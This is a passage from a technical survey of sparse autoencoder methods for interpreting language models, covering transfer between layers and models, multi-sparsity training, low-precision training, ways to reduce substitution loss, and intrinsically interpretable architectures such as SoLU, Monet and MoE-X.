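An SAE trained on one layer can also be a starting point for an SAE on another layer. In earlier experiments, Ghilardi's group transferred SAEs to later and earlier layers of the same model. The reconstructions were less accurate when the layers were further apart.

Fine-tuning a base model into a chat model often changes the residual stream less than moving several layers does. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tested a *Gemma Scope* SAE for the base version of Gemma 2 2B on both the base and chat versions. Substituting its reconstructions raised the prediction loss considerably in both, but only slightly more in the chat model (0.886) than in the base model (0.863). They measured this on web text, and the result might differ for conversations. Transfer also tends to fail on the few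 tokens whose activations are far larger than usual, such as the one that marks the start of a text.

Moving an SAE to a model of a different size is harder, because the activations have a different number of entries. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, train two maps between the residual streams of a small and a large model, one in each direction. Each map is a matrix multiplication plus an offset. To use the small model's SAE on the large model, they map an activation from the large model to the small one, run the SAE and map the result back. They can also merge the maps into the SAE's matrices, which gives an ordinary SAE that works directly on the large model's activations.

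A transferred SAE isn't good enough to use directly. Moving one from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B raised the unexplained share of variance from 0.21 to 0.42, partly because the transferred SAE can only read and write as many dimensions as the small model has. It works better as a starting point for training. On Pythia 160M, an SAE initialized from one for Pythia 70M reached an explained variance of around 90 percent with 30 to 50 percent fewer FLOPs than one trained from scratch, even counting the compute for the maps.

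With small dictionaries, training the maps took more compute than it saved. Chen and colleagues also assume that the activations are already stored, so their method reduces T but not A, and it needs activations from both models. The models in each pair came from the same family, and an SAE might transfer less well between models from different developers.

An existing SAE can also be upgraded with little compute, without changing models. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, Yin (2026) copies the weights of a trained SAE and replaces its fixed activation rule, such as ReLU or TopK, with a trainable rational function (a ratio of two polynomials). A short training run then adjusts the SAE while holding L0 at its old value. The upgrade adds 20 parameters and takes about 4 to 25 minutes on one consumer GPU. It improved reconstruction on all three language models Yin tried.

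### One SAE for several sparsity levels or sizes

Researchers often don't know in advance how many latents they want active per token. Using fewer makes the result easier to read but the reconstruction less accurate, so collections such as *Qwen-Scope* include more than one SAE for the same layer.

Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability*, replace these with a single SAE. Their method, HierarchicalTopK, ranks the active latents by strength and measures the reconstruction error with only the strongest one, then with the strongest two, and so on up to K. The training loss is the average of these errors:

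- loss = (1/K) × (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_K)

In the earlier example with x = (2.0, 1.0, 0.5), the strongest latent alone gives (2.0, 0, 0), with a squared error of 1.25. Adding the second reduces the error to 0.25, and adding the third rebuilds x exactly. With K = 3, the loss is (1.25 + 0.25 + 0)/3 = 0.5. Ordinary TopK with k = 3 would give a loss of zero here, so training would not push the first latent to be useful by itself.

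The method needs little extra compute because each reconstruction is the previous one plus one more term. A training step took 10.05 milliseconds, compared with 9.92 for an equally optimized TopK SAE, and used the same amount of memory. On Gemma 2 2B, one SAE trained with K = 128 matched or beat separate TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained for 32, 64 and 128 active latents, so one training run replaced three.

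Its automated interpretability score was also almost the same at 128 active latents as at 32, whereas ordinary SAEs trained for 128 scored lower than those trained for 32. It was not trained for more than 128 active latents, and above that number BatchTopK reconstructed activations better. Balagansky and colleagues tested only one language model and used no human raters.

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, does something similar for dictionary size. Its training loss adds the errors from several dictionaries, each of which contains all the smaller ones. For example, the first 16,384 latents, the first 32,768 and the full 65,536 are each trained to reconstruct the activation. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) combines this loss with the BatchTopK rule, so the encoder still runs only once per token.

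Pruning is an even simpler way to get SAEs of several sizes. In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025) sorted the latents of an ordinary TopK SAE by their mean squared activation and kept as many as they needed. They compared this with Matryoshka training on an early layer of Gemma 2 2B, using 50 million tokens.

At every size, the Matryoshka SAE had a lower reconstruction error and preserved the model's predictions better. But a language model could predict the activity of the ordinary SAE's latents more accurately from their descriptions, and pruning doesn't change the latents it keeps. The Matryoshka SAE's most readable latents were in its smallest dictionary, where the correlation between predicted and real activity averaged 0.74, compared with 0.57 for the full dictionary.

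In Peter and Søgaard's runs, Matryoshka training steps took about 1.25 times as long as ordinary ones. Training separate SAEs with 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents needs 1.75 times the encoder compute of training the largest alone, so one Matryoshka SAE takes roughly 70 percent as long as all three. Training only the largest and pruning it takes less than 60 percent as long. With either method, a large SAE reduced to a moderately smaller size did about as well as one trained at that size. Larger reductions worked less well. Reducing an SAE with 32,768 latents to 16,384 gave a better dictionary than reducing one with 65,536, probably because larger SAEs split one feature among several latents and pruning then removes some of them.

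### Training on fewer tokens

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million activations with otherwise identical ones trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to the 500-million reference even with 5 million activations, and closer still with 25 million. Scores for tasks such as finding a concept in a single latent or removing knowledge from the model sometimes rose and sometimes fell with more data.

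The latents differed much more. Ghosh's group paired each latent with one from the SAE trained on 500 million activations and counted a match if their encoder directions and their decoder directions each had a cosine similarity above 0.7. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, 2 percent of latents matched after training on 5 million activations, 17 percent after 25 million and 29 percent after 50 million. In one moderately similar pair from ReLU SAEs, the latent from the smaller run responded to words about cancer and other diseases, while the other responded to mathematics and code.

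More data might not remove all of this mismatch. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, cite an earlier finding that two SAEs for Llama-3-8B, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, shared only about 30 percent of their features. Still, a small run seems adequate for comparing SAE designs, but risky for drawing conclusions from individual latents.

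The experiment doesn't show that researchers can reduce A by the same factor, because Ghosh and colleagues ran the language model on the full stream of text and then discarded 90 to 99 percent of the activations. The activations they kept came from many more documents than a run stopped after 5 million tokens would cover, so that run might do worse.

Small runs are already cheap. Training six SAEs with 16,384 latents each on activations from the middle of Gemma 2 2B, over 200 million tokens, takes about 10¹⁸ FLOPs, including computing the activations. One Nvidia H100 GPU can do that in under an hour, for a dollar or two. For a larger model, *Less is Enough* (2026) reports training an SAE on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 4.41 hours on four H100s, or about 18 GPU-hours.

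### Lower precision and a million latents on one GPU

For large dictionaries, memory often runs out before compute does. Besides the weights and their gradients, training has to store two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of the squared gradient, which the usual optimizer, Adam, uses to set the size of each update. An SAE with 1,048,576 latents for Gemma 2 2B has 4.83 billion weights. With 32-bit numbers, the weights, gradients and averages take 72 of the 79 gibibytes (GiB) available on an H100, which leaves 7 GiB for processing tokens.

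In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, Goodfire (2026) tested eleven ways to use fewer bits for the weights, the matrix multiplications or the optimizer's averages. The main experiment used BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on activations for 500 million tokens from one layer of Gemma 2 2B or Qwen2.5-3B. Storing the weights in 16 bits and multiplying matrices in 8 bits had almost no effect on quality. Storing the optimizer's averages in 8 bits seriously reduced quality, but only on rare inputs.

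The damage showed up on tokens that Goodfire had deliberately left out of training, such as the one at the start of each text. In Gemma, activations at this token are about 14 times as long as usual. The table gives the reconstruction error there for SAEs with 32,768 latents, relative to a full-precision SAE, and the memory and time for SAEs with 1,048,576 latents. All rows below the first use 16-bit weights.

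| Precision of the optimizer's averages | Error on rare large activations | Peak memory (GiB) | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, with 32-bit weights | 1.00 | does not fit | – |
| 16-bit | 1.22 | 54.4 | 0.801 |
| 8-bit integer | 23.5 | 45.5 | 0.802 |
| 8-bit integer, stochastic rounding | 2.10 | 45.5 | 0.815 |
| 8-bit floating point | 65.7 | 45.5 | 0.761 |
| 4-bit integer | 24.4 | 77.3 | 0.987 |

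The 4-bit version needs more memory than the 8-bit one because the software library briefly expands both averages to 32 bits during each update.

Unfamiliarity doesn't explain the errors, because Goodfire also held out a class of tokens with smaller activations than usual, and every recipe's error on those tokens was within 24 percent of full precision's. The error also doesn't simply grow with activation size. At the start of a text, Qwen's activations are 55 times as long as usual, but 8-bit averages increased the error only 5.6-fold.

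Stochastic rounding prevents most of the damage. Suppose an average should rise by a tenth of the smallest increment that 8 bits can represent. Ordinary rounding leaves it unchanged, however often this happens. Stochastic rounding raises it by a full increment with a probability of one in ten, so its expected value is correct. This reduced the error on Gemma's text-start tokens from 23.5 to 2.1 times that of full precision. It took 1.6 percent more time per step and no extra memory.

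JumpReLU SAEs had a different problem. Because training adjusts their thresholds, errors in the updates can change the sparsity. With the same settings and a target of 100 active latents, Goodfire got 17 in full precision, 70 with 8-bit averages and 86 with stochastic rounding as well. These differences didn't show up in the training loss. Full precision was the furthest from the target, but Goodfire couldn't compare the quality of the three SAEs because their sparsity differed.

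The thresholds moved about 13 times less per step with 8-bit averages, because rounding removed most of each update. Keeping only the thresholds' averages in full precision fixed this. In a shorter test with only one random seed, this fix gave 27 active latents, compared with 20 in full precision and 331 with 8-bit averages throughout.

Lower precision also makes training faster. With 262,144 latents, 8-bit averages and 16-bit weights reduced peak memory from 49.6 to 22.5 GiB and the time per step from 0.179 to 0.127 seconds. At first, every recipe Goodfire tried ran out of memory at the same dictionary size, because a few small quantities kept in 32 bits caused the software to convert the largest array to 32 bits too.

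Recomputation also saves memory. Training normally keeps the latents' responses in memory until it has calculated the gradients. Goodfire instead processed the dictionary in blocks of 65,536 latents, discarded the intermediate results and recalculated them when needed. This halved peak memory but made each step 31 to 39 percent slower.

With recomputation and low precision together, an SAE with 1,048,576 latents trained on one H100 alongside Gemma 2 2B, using 56.5 GiB and taking 0.78 seconds per step of 4,096 tokens. At that speed, 500 million tokens would take about 27 hours. But Goodfire ran only 200 steps and measured quality only up to 524,288 latents, so the million-latent run shows that training fits on the GPU, not that it produces a good SAE. Recomputation at full precision already reached 524,288 latents, so low precision accounts for one doubling of the SAE's size.

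Goodfire recommends 16-bit weights and 8-bit averages with stochastic rounding, plus full-precision averages for any learned thresholds. But its own results suggest that 16-bit averages are better when memory allows. At a million latents, they need only 9 GiB more than 8-bit averages and should still fit on an H100 alongside Gemma 2 2B. They increased the rare-token error by 22 percent, compared with 110 percent for 8-bit averages, though the 22 percent figure comes from a single training run.

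### Why standard benchmarks missed the damage

Goodfire also ran a standard benchmark that tests whether a few latents are enough to classify text, and averaged the scores over 113 tasks. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using 8-bit averages lowered the score by 0.0027 on Gemma and 0.0015 on Qwen, less than the variation of 0.0056 and 0.0040 between full-precision SAEs that differed only in their random seed. Using 8-bit averages also had no clear effect on a test of whether researchers can use the latents to change one fact in the model without changing others.

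The benchmark did detect harm from 4-bit averages, and repeating the evaluation adds little noise. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports that scores of this kind varied by no more than 0.3 percent over five repeats on the same SAE, which is precise enough to detect differences of about 0.01. The main difficulty is that the damaged tokens make up a fraction of a percent of the text, so they hardly affect an average over ordinary tokens. Across twelve SAEs of different sizes trained on different amounts of data, benchmark scores ranged only from 0.775 to 0.792, while the ratio of each SAE's error on rare tokens to its error on ordinary ones ranged from 8 to 5,508.

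Researchers often leave out the first token of a text when they analyse a model, as Ghosh and colleagues did, and for them the damage may be harmless. It is more serious for anyone who wants to monitor a model on all its inputs, because other special tokens later in the text were also affected.

Including the large activations causes the opposite problem, because they can dominate the score. Delisle and Tan found that in several language models, these activations put more than 90 percent of the variance at a middle layer along one direction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, only about 0.11 percent of the variance lies outside that direction, so Delisle and Tan's SAEs could explain 99.96 percent of the variance overall while explaining only 67 percent of the variance outside it.

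Leaving out the first token doesn't always help. It reduced the dominant direction's share from 97 to 3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share was still 99.7 percent. Delisle and Tan instead removed that direction from the activations before training and added it back to the SAE's output. In the most affected models, this reduced the harm to the model's predictions by up to 44 percent at the same sparsity.

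## Reducing the loss when an autoencoder stands in for the model's activations

A language model predicts less well when researchers replace its real activations with an SAE's reconstructions. They usually measure this substitution loss as the increase in the model's prediction loss, in nats. The prediction loss for one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If that probability falls from 50 to 45 percent, the loss rises from 0.69 to 0.80 nats. A substitution loss of 0.1 nats therefore means that the probability of the correct token falls by roughly a tenth on a typical prediction.

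An SAE's reconstruction error also limits what people can explain with the SAE. Researchers who trace a behaviour through an SAE's latents usually have to add an "error node" that carries the missing part of the activation. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, notes that this node is often among the most important contributors to the result.

### Why a small error can do a lot of damage

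Squared error measures only the size of an error, but its effect on later layers also depends on its direction. In the earlier example, the SAE rebuilt the activation (2.0, 1.0, 0.5) as (2.0, 0.6, 0.8), an error of length 0.5. A neuron that reads along the direction (0, 0.6, 0.8) receives an input of 1.0 either way, so the error has no effect on it. A neuron that reads along (0, 0.8, −0.6) should receive 0.5 but receives 0.

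SAE errors seem to be about as harmful as other realistic errors of the same length. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found that SAE errors changed GPT-2's predictions much more than random errors of the same length, which other researchers had already noticed and found puzzling. But random directions are a poor comparison, because real activations vary much more along some directions than others. When Lee and Heimersheim instead took the direction of the error from the difference between two unrelated real activations, it did about as much damage as the SAE error, although the match varied between layers.

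*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of an SAE's error vector, and that larger SAEs mostly reconstruct the same contexts poorly as smaller ones do. A bigger dictionary may therefore be an inefficient way to reduce the loss.

### Training on the model's predictions

The most direct remedy is to train the SAE to preserve the model's predictions. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, do this in four steps:

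1. They run the model on a text and record its probabilities for every next token.
2. They run it again with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the activation at one layer.
3. They compute the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities. This is zero if they are identical and, unlike the prediction loss, it also counts changes to tokens that didn't come next.
4. They pass gradients back through the later layers and update only the SAE, using the KL divergence plus a sparsity penalty as the loss.

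In the middle of GPT-2 small, an ordinary SAE with 43 active latents per token raised the prediction loss by 0.228 nats, while an end-to-end SAE with 40 raised it by 0.099. An ordinary SAE needed 69 active latents to raise the loss as little as an end-to-end SAE with 28. Doubling the ordinary SAE's training data or enlarging its dictionary by two-thirds made no noticeable difference.

End-to-end training takes more compute because it can't stop each forward pass halfway through the model or share the activations among several SAEs. Each SAE needs its own two forward passes and a backward pass, which together take about four times as much compute as one forward pass. Karvonen estimates that for six SAEs on the middle layer, running the model takes up to 4 × 2 × 6 = 48 times as much compute. Braun and colleagues found that training a single SAE on GPT-2 small took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

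End-to-end training also has to use consecutive tokens, because attention in the later layers depends on the surrounding text. Ordinary training shuffles activations from many documents, which tends to produce better SAEs.

A more basic worry is that the SAE may lead the model to the right predictions through different computations. For example, it could learn a direction that triggers an operation in a later layer that the model doesn't normally use on a given text. Braun's group found signs of this: the activations after an end-to-end SAE were much further from the originals at every later layer, and training from a different random seed gave quite different latents.

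They reduced the problem by adding the squared error at all the later layers to the training loss. With 37 active latents, this version raised GPT-2's loss by 0.124 nats, still far less than the ordinary SAE did. Its activations in the last few layers were about as close to the originals as the ordinary SAE's. Training with different seeds gave similar latents, which were at least as interpretable as the ordinary SAE's in automated tests.

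It is less clear that individual end-to-end latents matter more to the model. When Lee and Heimersheim pushed GPT-2's activations along single latent directions, latents from ordinary SAEs changed the predictions at least as much as end-to-end latents did, contrary to their expectation. The comparison may not be entirely fair, because they matched the SAEs by the number of active latents, and end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance at the same number.

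### A short fine-tune at the end

Karvonen gets most of the benefit by training the SAE in the ordinary way and using the model's predictions only at the end. Of 500 million training tokens, the first 475 million use squared error alone. The last 25 million use

- loss = ½ × (squared error + α × KL divergence)

where α is the squared error divided by the KL divergence, recalculated for every batch. If the squared error is 0.2 and the KL divergence is 0.001, α is 200 and the total is still 0.2. The two terms therefore count equally, and the loss stays on its original scale, so researchers can keep the sparsity penalty they have already tuned. Without this adjustment they would have to find a suitable α by hand, and the ratio between the terms ranged from about 50 to 1,000 in Karvonen's experiments.

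The fine-tune reduced the substitution loss by 20 to 50 percent. For an autoencoder with 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training at 40, 80 and 160 active latents per token, in about half the time. At 20 active latents it did worse and was still improving after 25 million tokens.

The fine-tune takes much less compute than end-to-end training. If each token takes the equivalent of four forward passes, fine-tuning on 25 million tokens takes 100 million passes, while full end-to-end training on 500 million tokens would take 2 billion. The ordinary phase takes the equivalent of about 240 million passes if each pass stops halfway through the model, so the fine-tune adds roughly 40 percent to the compute spent on running the model.

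Karvonen also tried correcting the reconstruction with a small network after the SAE, which gave about 60 percent of the fine-tune's improvement. Adding the network after the fine-tune brought almost no further improvement. Even a very restricted update to the SAE's weights achieved more than half of the fine-tune's improvement. Much of the damage seems to have one simple cause that several methods can correct.

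A lower substitution loss did not reliably make the latents more useful. On benchmarks, fine-tuning made ReLU SAEs better at identifying concepts with a few latents but worse at removing a spurious correlation from a classifier. The scores of TopK SAEs changed less, with some rising and others falling. SAEs trained end-to-end from the start scored notably lower than ordinary ones on several benchmarks, despite their low substitution loss. Karvonen suspects that the unshuffled text lowered their scores, but also suggests that end-to-end latents might describe the model's computation more accurately and be harder to interpret. The benchmark results are consistent with either explanation.

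At Google, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a few of the *Gemma Scope 2* SAEs with this method, adding a setting for the weight of the KL divergence relative to the squared error.

### Fitting the model to the SAE

Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, leave the SAE as it is and change the language model around it. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune a model cheaply. It keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B:

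- output = Wx + ABx

A square matrix 2,304 entries wide has 5.3 million weights, while the adapter matrices A and B have only 295,000 between them if their shorter sides are 64 entries long. Training adjusts A and B so that the model with the SAE inserted predicts the same tokens as the original model. The adapters can go in every layer with a TopK SAE, but they have to come after a JumpReLU SAE because earlier adapters could change how many latents are active.

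Chen, Engels and Tegmark tested this on *Gemma Scope* SAEs with 15 million tokens of training. The adapters closed 30 to 55 percent of the gap between the model's loss with and without the SAE, and the percentage was higher for larger models. On Gemma 2 2B, an SAE with adapters took 12 hours of training to reach a loss of 2.57 nats, while an end-to-end SAE took 243 hours. The advantage was smaller on Llama 3.2 1B, where the end-to-end SAE eventually reached a lower loss than the adapters. The end-to-end SAEs were still improving after more than a week, and better-tuned settings might have made them faster.

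With the adapters, the later layers learn to work with what the SAE preserves, but the SAE's description of the activation does not become more complete. If the adapters all come after the SAE, its latents and reconstructions are exactly the same as before. An adapter on the next layer alone achieved 88 percent of the improvement from adapting all the later layers. Reassuringly, activations in the adapted model moved slightly closer to those of the original, so the adapted model doesn't seem to reach the same predictions in a very different way.

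But the explanation now applies to the adapted model, so using it to explain the original model's answers requires assuming that the two work alike. Deploying the adapted model instead means changing a model to suit its explanation, which is a small step towards interpretability by design, and any loss of ability then affects users. So far that loss looks small. With no SAE inserted, the adapters changed scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 49.3 to 50.0 percent for Gemma 2 2B, from 70.0 to 68.8 for the 9B model and from 72.1 to 72.7 for the 27B model.

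There is little reason to accept this complication for a single SAE. When Karvonen compared the methods on Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuning the SAE worked slightly better than putting adapters in every layer and much better than putting them only after the SAE. Adapters may be more useful when researchers insert SAEs at several layers at once, because each SAE then receives activations that the previous ones have distorted. With SAEs at seven layers, Llama 3.1 8B had a loss of 7.83 nats, which adapters reduced to 2.78.

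### Taking massive activations out of the SAE's job

The remedy that takes the least compute needs no gradients from the language model. It deals with the massive activations of a few tokens, which in many models put most of the variance along one direction and inflate the explained variance. These activations carry little information about the text, but they let attention heads put their weight on those tokens when no other token is relevant.

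Delisle and Tan show how this direction also uses up latents. Suppose an activation is (100, 0), with the dominant direction first. One latent with the direction (1, 0) could rebuild it, but so could two latents with the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each at a value of 83.3, because their second entries cancel. TopK doesn't penalize large values, so both solutions have the same loss, and different training runs end with different ones. On tokens with massive activations, SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B used about 63 of their 64 active latents on directions that partly overlapped with the dominant one.

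Such latents can also look more important than they are. Removing one of the two latents in the example leaves (50, −66.7) or (50, 66.7), with a large error in the second entry, which should be zero. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no counterpart in a second SAE trained from a different seed.

Delisle and Tan's bypass avoids this by removing the dominant direction from the SAE's input and adding its exact component back to the output. The table gives the resulting substitution loss for SAEs with 64 active latents at a middle layer.

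| Model | Variance along the dominant direction | Ordinary SAE (nats) | With bypass (nats) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 0.080 | 0.078 | 2.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 0.089 | 0.084 | 4.7% |
| Pythia 70M | 81.9% | 0.176 | 0.175 | 0.6% |
| Pythia 160M | 93.1% | 0.159 | 0.147 | 7.8% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 95.5% | 0.238 | 0.213 | 10.6% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 96.2% | 0.108 | 0.097 | 10.4% |
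| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 0.089 | 0.086 | 3.2% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.081 | 0.074 | 8.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.115 | 0.065 | 43.8% |

The benefit is large only for Qwen, where almost all the variance lies along one direction. Llama gains less than its 96.7 percent would suggest, probably because its massive activations occur almost entirely at the first token of a text. The figures come from one SAE of each kind per model, each trained on only 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text, so the smallest differences may not be reliable.

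The bypass passes one extra number per token around the SAE, so the latents no longer have to account for it. That extra number explains only part of the improvement. When Delisle and Tan removed one active latent to compensate, the SAE kept 99.4 percent of its gain in reconstruction accuracy on Qwen and 68 to 80 percent on three other models.

### How much loss remains

None of these methods comes close to eliminating the substitution loss in general. With the bypass, the loss ranges from 0.065 to 0.213 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 6 to 19 percent. With the adapters, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.17 nats on the *Gemma Scope* SAEs, depending on the model, the layer and the number of active latents. Even a gap of this size can be equivalent to losing a large share of a model's training compute, as it was for GPT-4.

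Adapters recovered only part of the MMLU accuracy that Gemma 2 models lost when one SAE was inserted. The 2B model's score fell from 49.3 to 44.2 percent with the SAE and recovered to 45.8 with adapters. The 9B model fell from 70.0 to 64.2 and recovered to 65.7. The 27B model lost much less, falling from 72.1 to 70.9 and recovering to 71.3.

All of these figures are for an SAE at a single layer, but tracing a computation through the model requires SAEs at several layers. Chen, Engels and Tegmark put SAEs at only three of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers and measured a loss of 3.55 nats without adapters and 2.45 nats with them. The adapted model with three SAEs predicted text better than the unadapted model did with one, but its loss rose to 2.78 nats with seven.

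## Changing a model's layers so that each unit has one meaning

Some researchers see the remaining substitution loss as a reason to stop explaining ordinary models after training, because an explanation based on a reconstruction misses whatever the reconstruction leaves out. They would rather train a model whose parts people can understand directly. The LessWrong forum post *a research bet on sae like expert architectures* describes the goal as making interpretability "a structural property of the model" instead of a reconstruction problem.

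Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, measured how much SAE reconstructions lower a model's performance. Gemma 2 2B averaged 57.1 percent on eight benchmarks. The average fell to 47.3 percent with *Gemma Scope* SAEs on the MLP outputs and to 33.7 percent with SAEs on the residual stream. A single SAE usually lowers performance much less, so Park's group probably inserted them at many layers at once.

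In their 2026 survey, Gao and colleagues count a design as intrinsically interpretable if its readable components lie on the main path of the computation, so that changing one directly changes the output. They sort the designs into five overlapping groups:

| Design principle | What the designer constrains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional transparency | The mathematical form of the computation | Networks that add up a separate learned function of each input |
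| Concept alignment | The meaning of the units | Layers of labelled concepts |
| Representational decomposability | How the model combines separate pieces of meaning | Backpack models, which predict from a weighted sum of fixed "sense vectors" for each word |
| Explicit modularization | Which modules process each token | Monet and MoE-X |
| Latent sparsity induction | How many units are active, or how many weights are nonzero | Weight-sparse transformers |

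### Softmax linear units

Anthropic tried a small change to the MLP in 2022. Many language models then used the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, which multiplies each neuron's input by a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on that neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced it with a function that makes the neurons compete:

- SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

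Here x is the vector of inputs to all the neurons in the layer. The softmax turns x into positive shares that add up to 1, with large inputs getting most of the total, and SoLU multiplies each input by its share. For example, the vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same length. SoLU turns the first into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which is only a quarter as long. A feature with its own neuron passes through almost unchanged, while one spread over several neurons shrinks, which favors aligning features with neurons during training.

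Models that used SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30 to 50 percent smaller, and the gap was wider for larger models. Elhage's group recovered the performance by adding a LayerNorm after the SoLU, a standard step that subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. At every size up to 50 billion parameters, the resulting models performed like ordinary models between 5 percent smaller and 5 percent larger. The difference in loss was usually within 0.01 nats, and training was less than 1 percent slower.

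To measure interpretability, members of the team rated neurons without knowing which model they came from. They spent a minute or two per neuron looking at about 20 texts that strongly activated it, and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 percent of the strongest activations. At each of five model sizes, they rated 60 neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from the ordinary model. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 60 percent of neurons were rated interpretable with SoLU, compared with 35 percent without it. In the largest model, which had 64 layers, the figures were 42 and 33 percent, a difference of about five neurons out of 60 that could easily be chance.

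The added normalization also undermined the design. Suppose a feature is spread over four neurons as (1, 1, −1, −1). SoLU shrinks this to about (0.44, 0.44, −0.06, −0.06), but LayerNorm restores it to (1, 1, −1, −1). Later layers can therefore still use the feature, but it looks weak to anyone who reads the neurons before normalization, as the raters did.

Elhage's group found signs of this in a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". One member of the group sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. After the normalization, the neuron's weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words. The check was informal and not blinded, but it suggests that SoLU made some features easier to read and hid others. The group took the recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition, because it happened when the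 model could again spread features over several neurons.

Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about their ratings too. The raters saw only strong activations, and a neuron that has one meaning when strongly active may have others when weakly active. SoLU in particular encourages neurons to have one meaning when strongly active, so the ratings probably overstated how interpretable its neurons are.

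### Monet: hundreds of thousands of experts

Another response to superposition is to give the model more units, so that fewer features have to share them. A wider MLP takes more compute for every token, but a mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer, the design that Switch SAEs borrow, is made of small MLPs called experts and can add units without using all of them for every token. Ordinary MoE models typically have 8 to 128 experts per layer, far fewer than the number of features a model is likely to need.

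Monet has 262,144 experts in each layer. Storing that many separately would take too much memory, so Park and colleagues assemble each expert from two parts, much as KronSAE assembles latents from pre-latents. There are 512 parts of each kind, and every pairing is an expert (512 × 512 = 262,144). The router scores the two kinds of part independently and multiplies the results. If it gives one part a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.5, the expert they form has a weight of 0.3. Two extra loss terms train the router to use all the parts evenly overall and to give some of them high weights for each token.

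In the "horizontal" version, one part computes the expert's neurons and the other turns them into an output. In the "vertical" version, each part supplies half of the neurons and half of the output. Park's group compared both with ordinary models in the style of Meta's LLaMA, trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The table gives average scores on the eight benchmarks for the vertical version, which did better than the horizontal one.

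| Parameters, ordinary and Monet | Ordinary, no examples in prompt | Monet, no examples | Ordinary, five examples | Monet, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million and 850 million | 46.3% | 45.3% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| 1.3 billion and 1.4 billion | 48.4% | 47.8% | 51.8% | 51.0% |
| 3.8 billion and 4.1 billion | 52.0% | 51.1% | 56.7% | 55.0% |

Monet lost 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points, even though it had 8 to 10 percent more parameters. The horizontal version lost up to 3.2 points.

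The evidence that the experts are interpretable comes from examples and from tests that delete experts, not from blind ratings. One expert responds to the names of US states. Another responds to "Bay" in "Bayesian", and a third responds to "Bay" in place names such as "Bay Area". In a Monet model trained on code, Park's group deleted the experts associated with one programming language at a time. The share of problems the model solved within 100 attempts fell by 9 to 31 percentage points in the deleted language, but by an average of 0.6 to 1.8 points across the other five.

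In a similar test on academic subjects, an expert counted as belonging to a subject if the router was at least twice as likely to use it for that subject as for any other. No expert in OLMoE, an ordinary open MoE model, met this standard. Monet's knowledge is therefore easier to separate by subject, but deleting a whole group of experts doesn't show that each expert has a single meaning.

### MoE-X: fewer active neurons in each expert

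Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, focus on the neurons inside the experts. They point out that an MoE layer is equivalent to one very wide MLP. This MLP contains the neurons of all the experts, each multiplied by its expert's routing weight, which is zero for unselected experts. With eight experts of 2,048 neurons each, the layer has 16,384 neurons, and at most 4,096 are active when the router selects two experts. Their design, MoE-X, makes two changes to reduce the number of active neurons further.

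First, the experts use a ReLU instead of a GELU, which makes many neurons in a selected expert output exactly zero. In a model trained on chess games, this cut the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166.

Second, the router favours experts that are likely to have few active neurons. Counting them directly would mean running every expert, so it estimates the number from the averages and variances of each expert's weights. If the inputs to an expert's neurons follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected number of active neurons is:

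- D × Φ(μ/σ)

Here D is the number of neurons in the expert and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an expert with 2,048 neurons, a ratio of 0 gives 1,024 active neurons and a ratio of −1.5 gives about 137, so the router would rank an expert with the second ratio higher. The estimate correlated strongly with the true number of active neurons.

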